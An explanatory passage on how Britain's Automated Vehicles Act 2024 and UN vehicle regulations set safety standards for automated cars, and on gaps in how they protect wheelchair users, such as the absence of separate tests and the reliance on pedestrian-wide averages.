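Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead of listing the people a car must recognise. The government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety overall. The first aim implicitly covers wheelchair users, because a careful driver brakes for them. The second could be met even if the roads became more dangerous for wheelchair users, as long as the safety gains for other people were larger. The Law Commission had warned about this kind of unfair distribution of risk.

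The Act mentions disabled people, but as passengers. Before allowing an automated taxi or bus service, officials must consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. Protection for people outside the vehicle depends largely on the safety principles. The government began gathering evidence on these in 2025 and has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

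United Nations Regulation No. 157, already in force, covers automated driving on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians are not allowed. It still requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, when the car is moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour and the pedestrian at up to 5. It sets no separate test for wheelchair users, some of whom travel faster than 5 kilometres per hour.

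A broader UN regulation, which also covers automated driving on ordinary roads, was scheduled for a vote in June 2026. Its drafts require the manufacturer to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An assessor could ask for the miss rate for wheelchair users and the number of people that rate is based on. But if nobody asks, a manufacturer could submit an average for all pedestrians.
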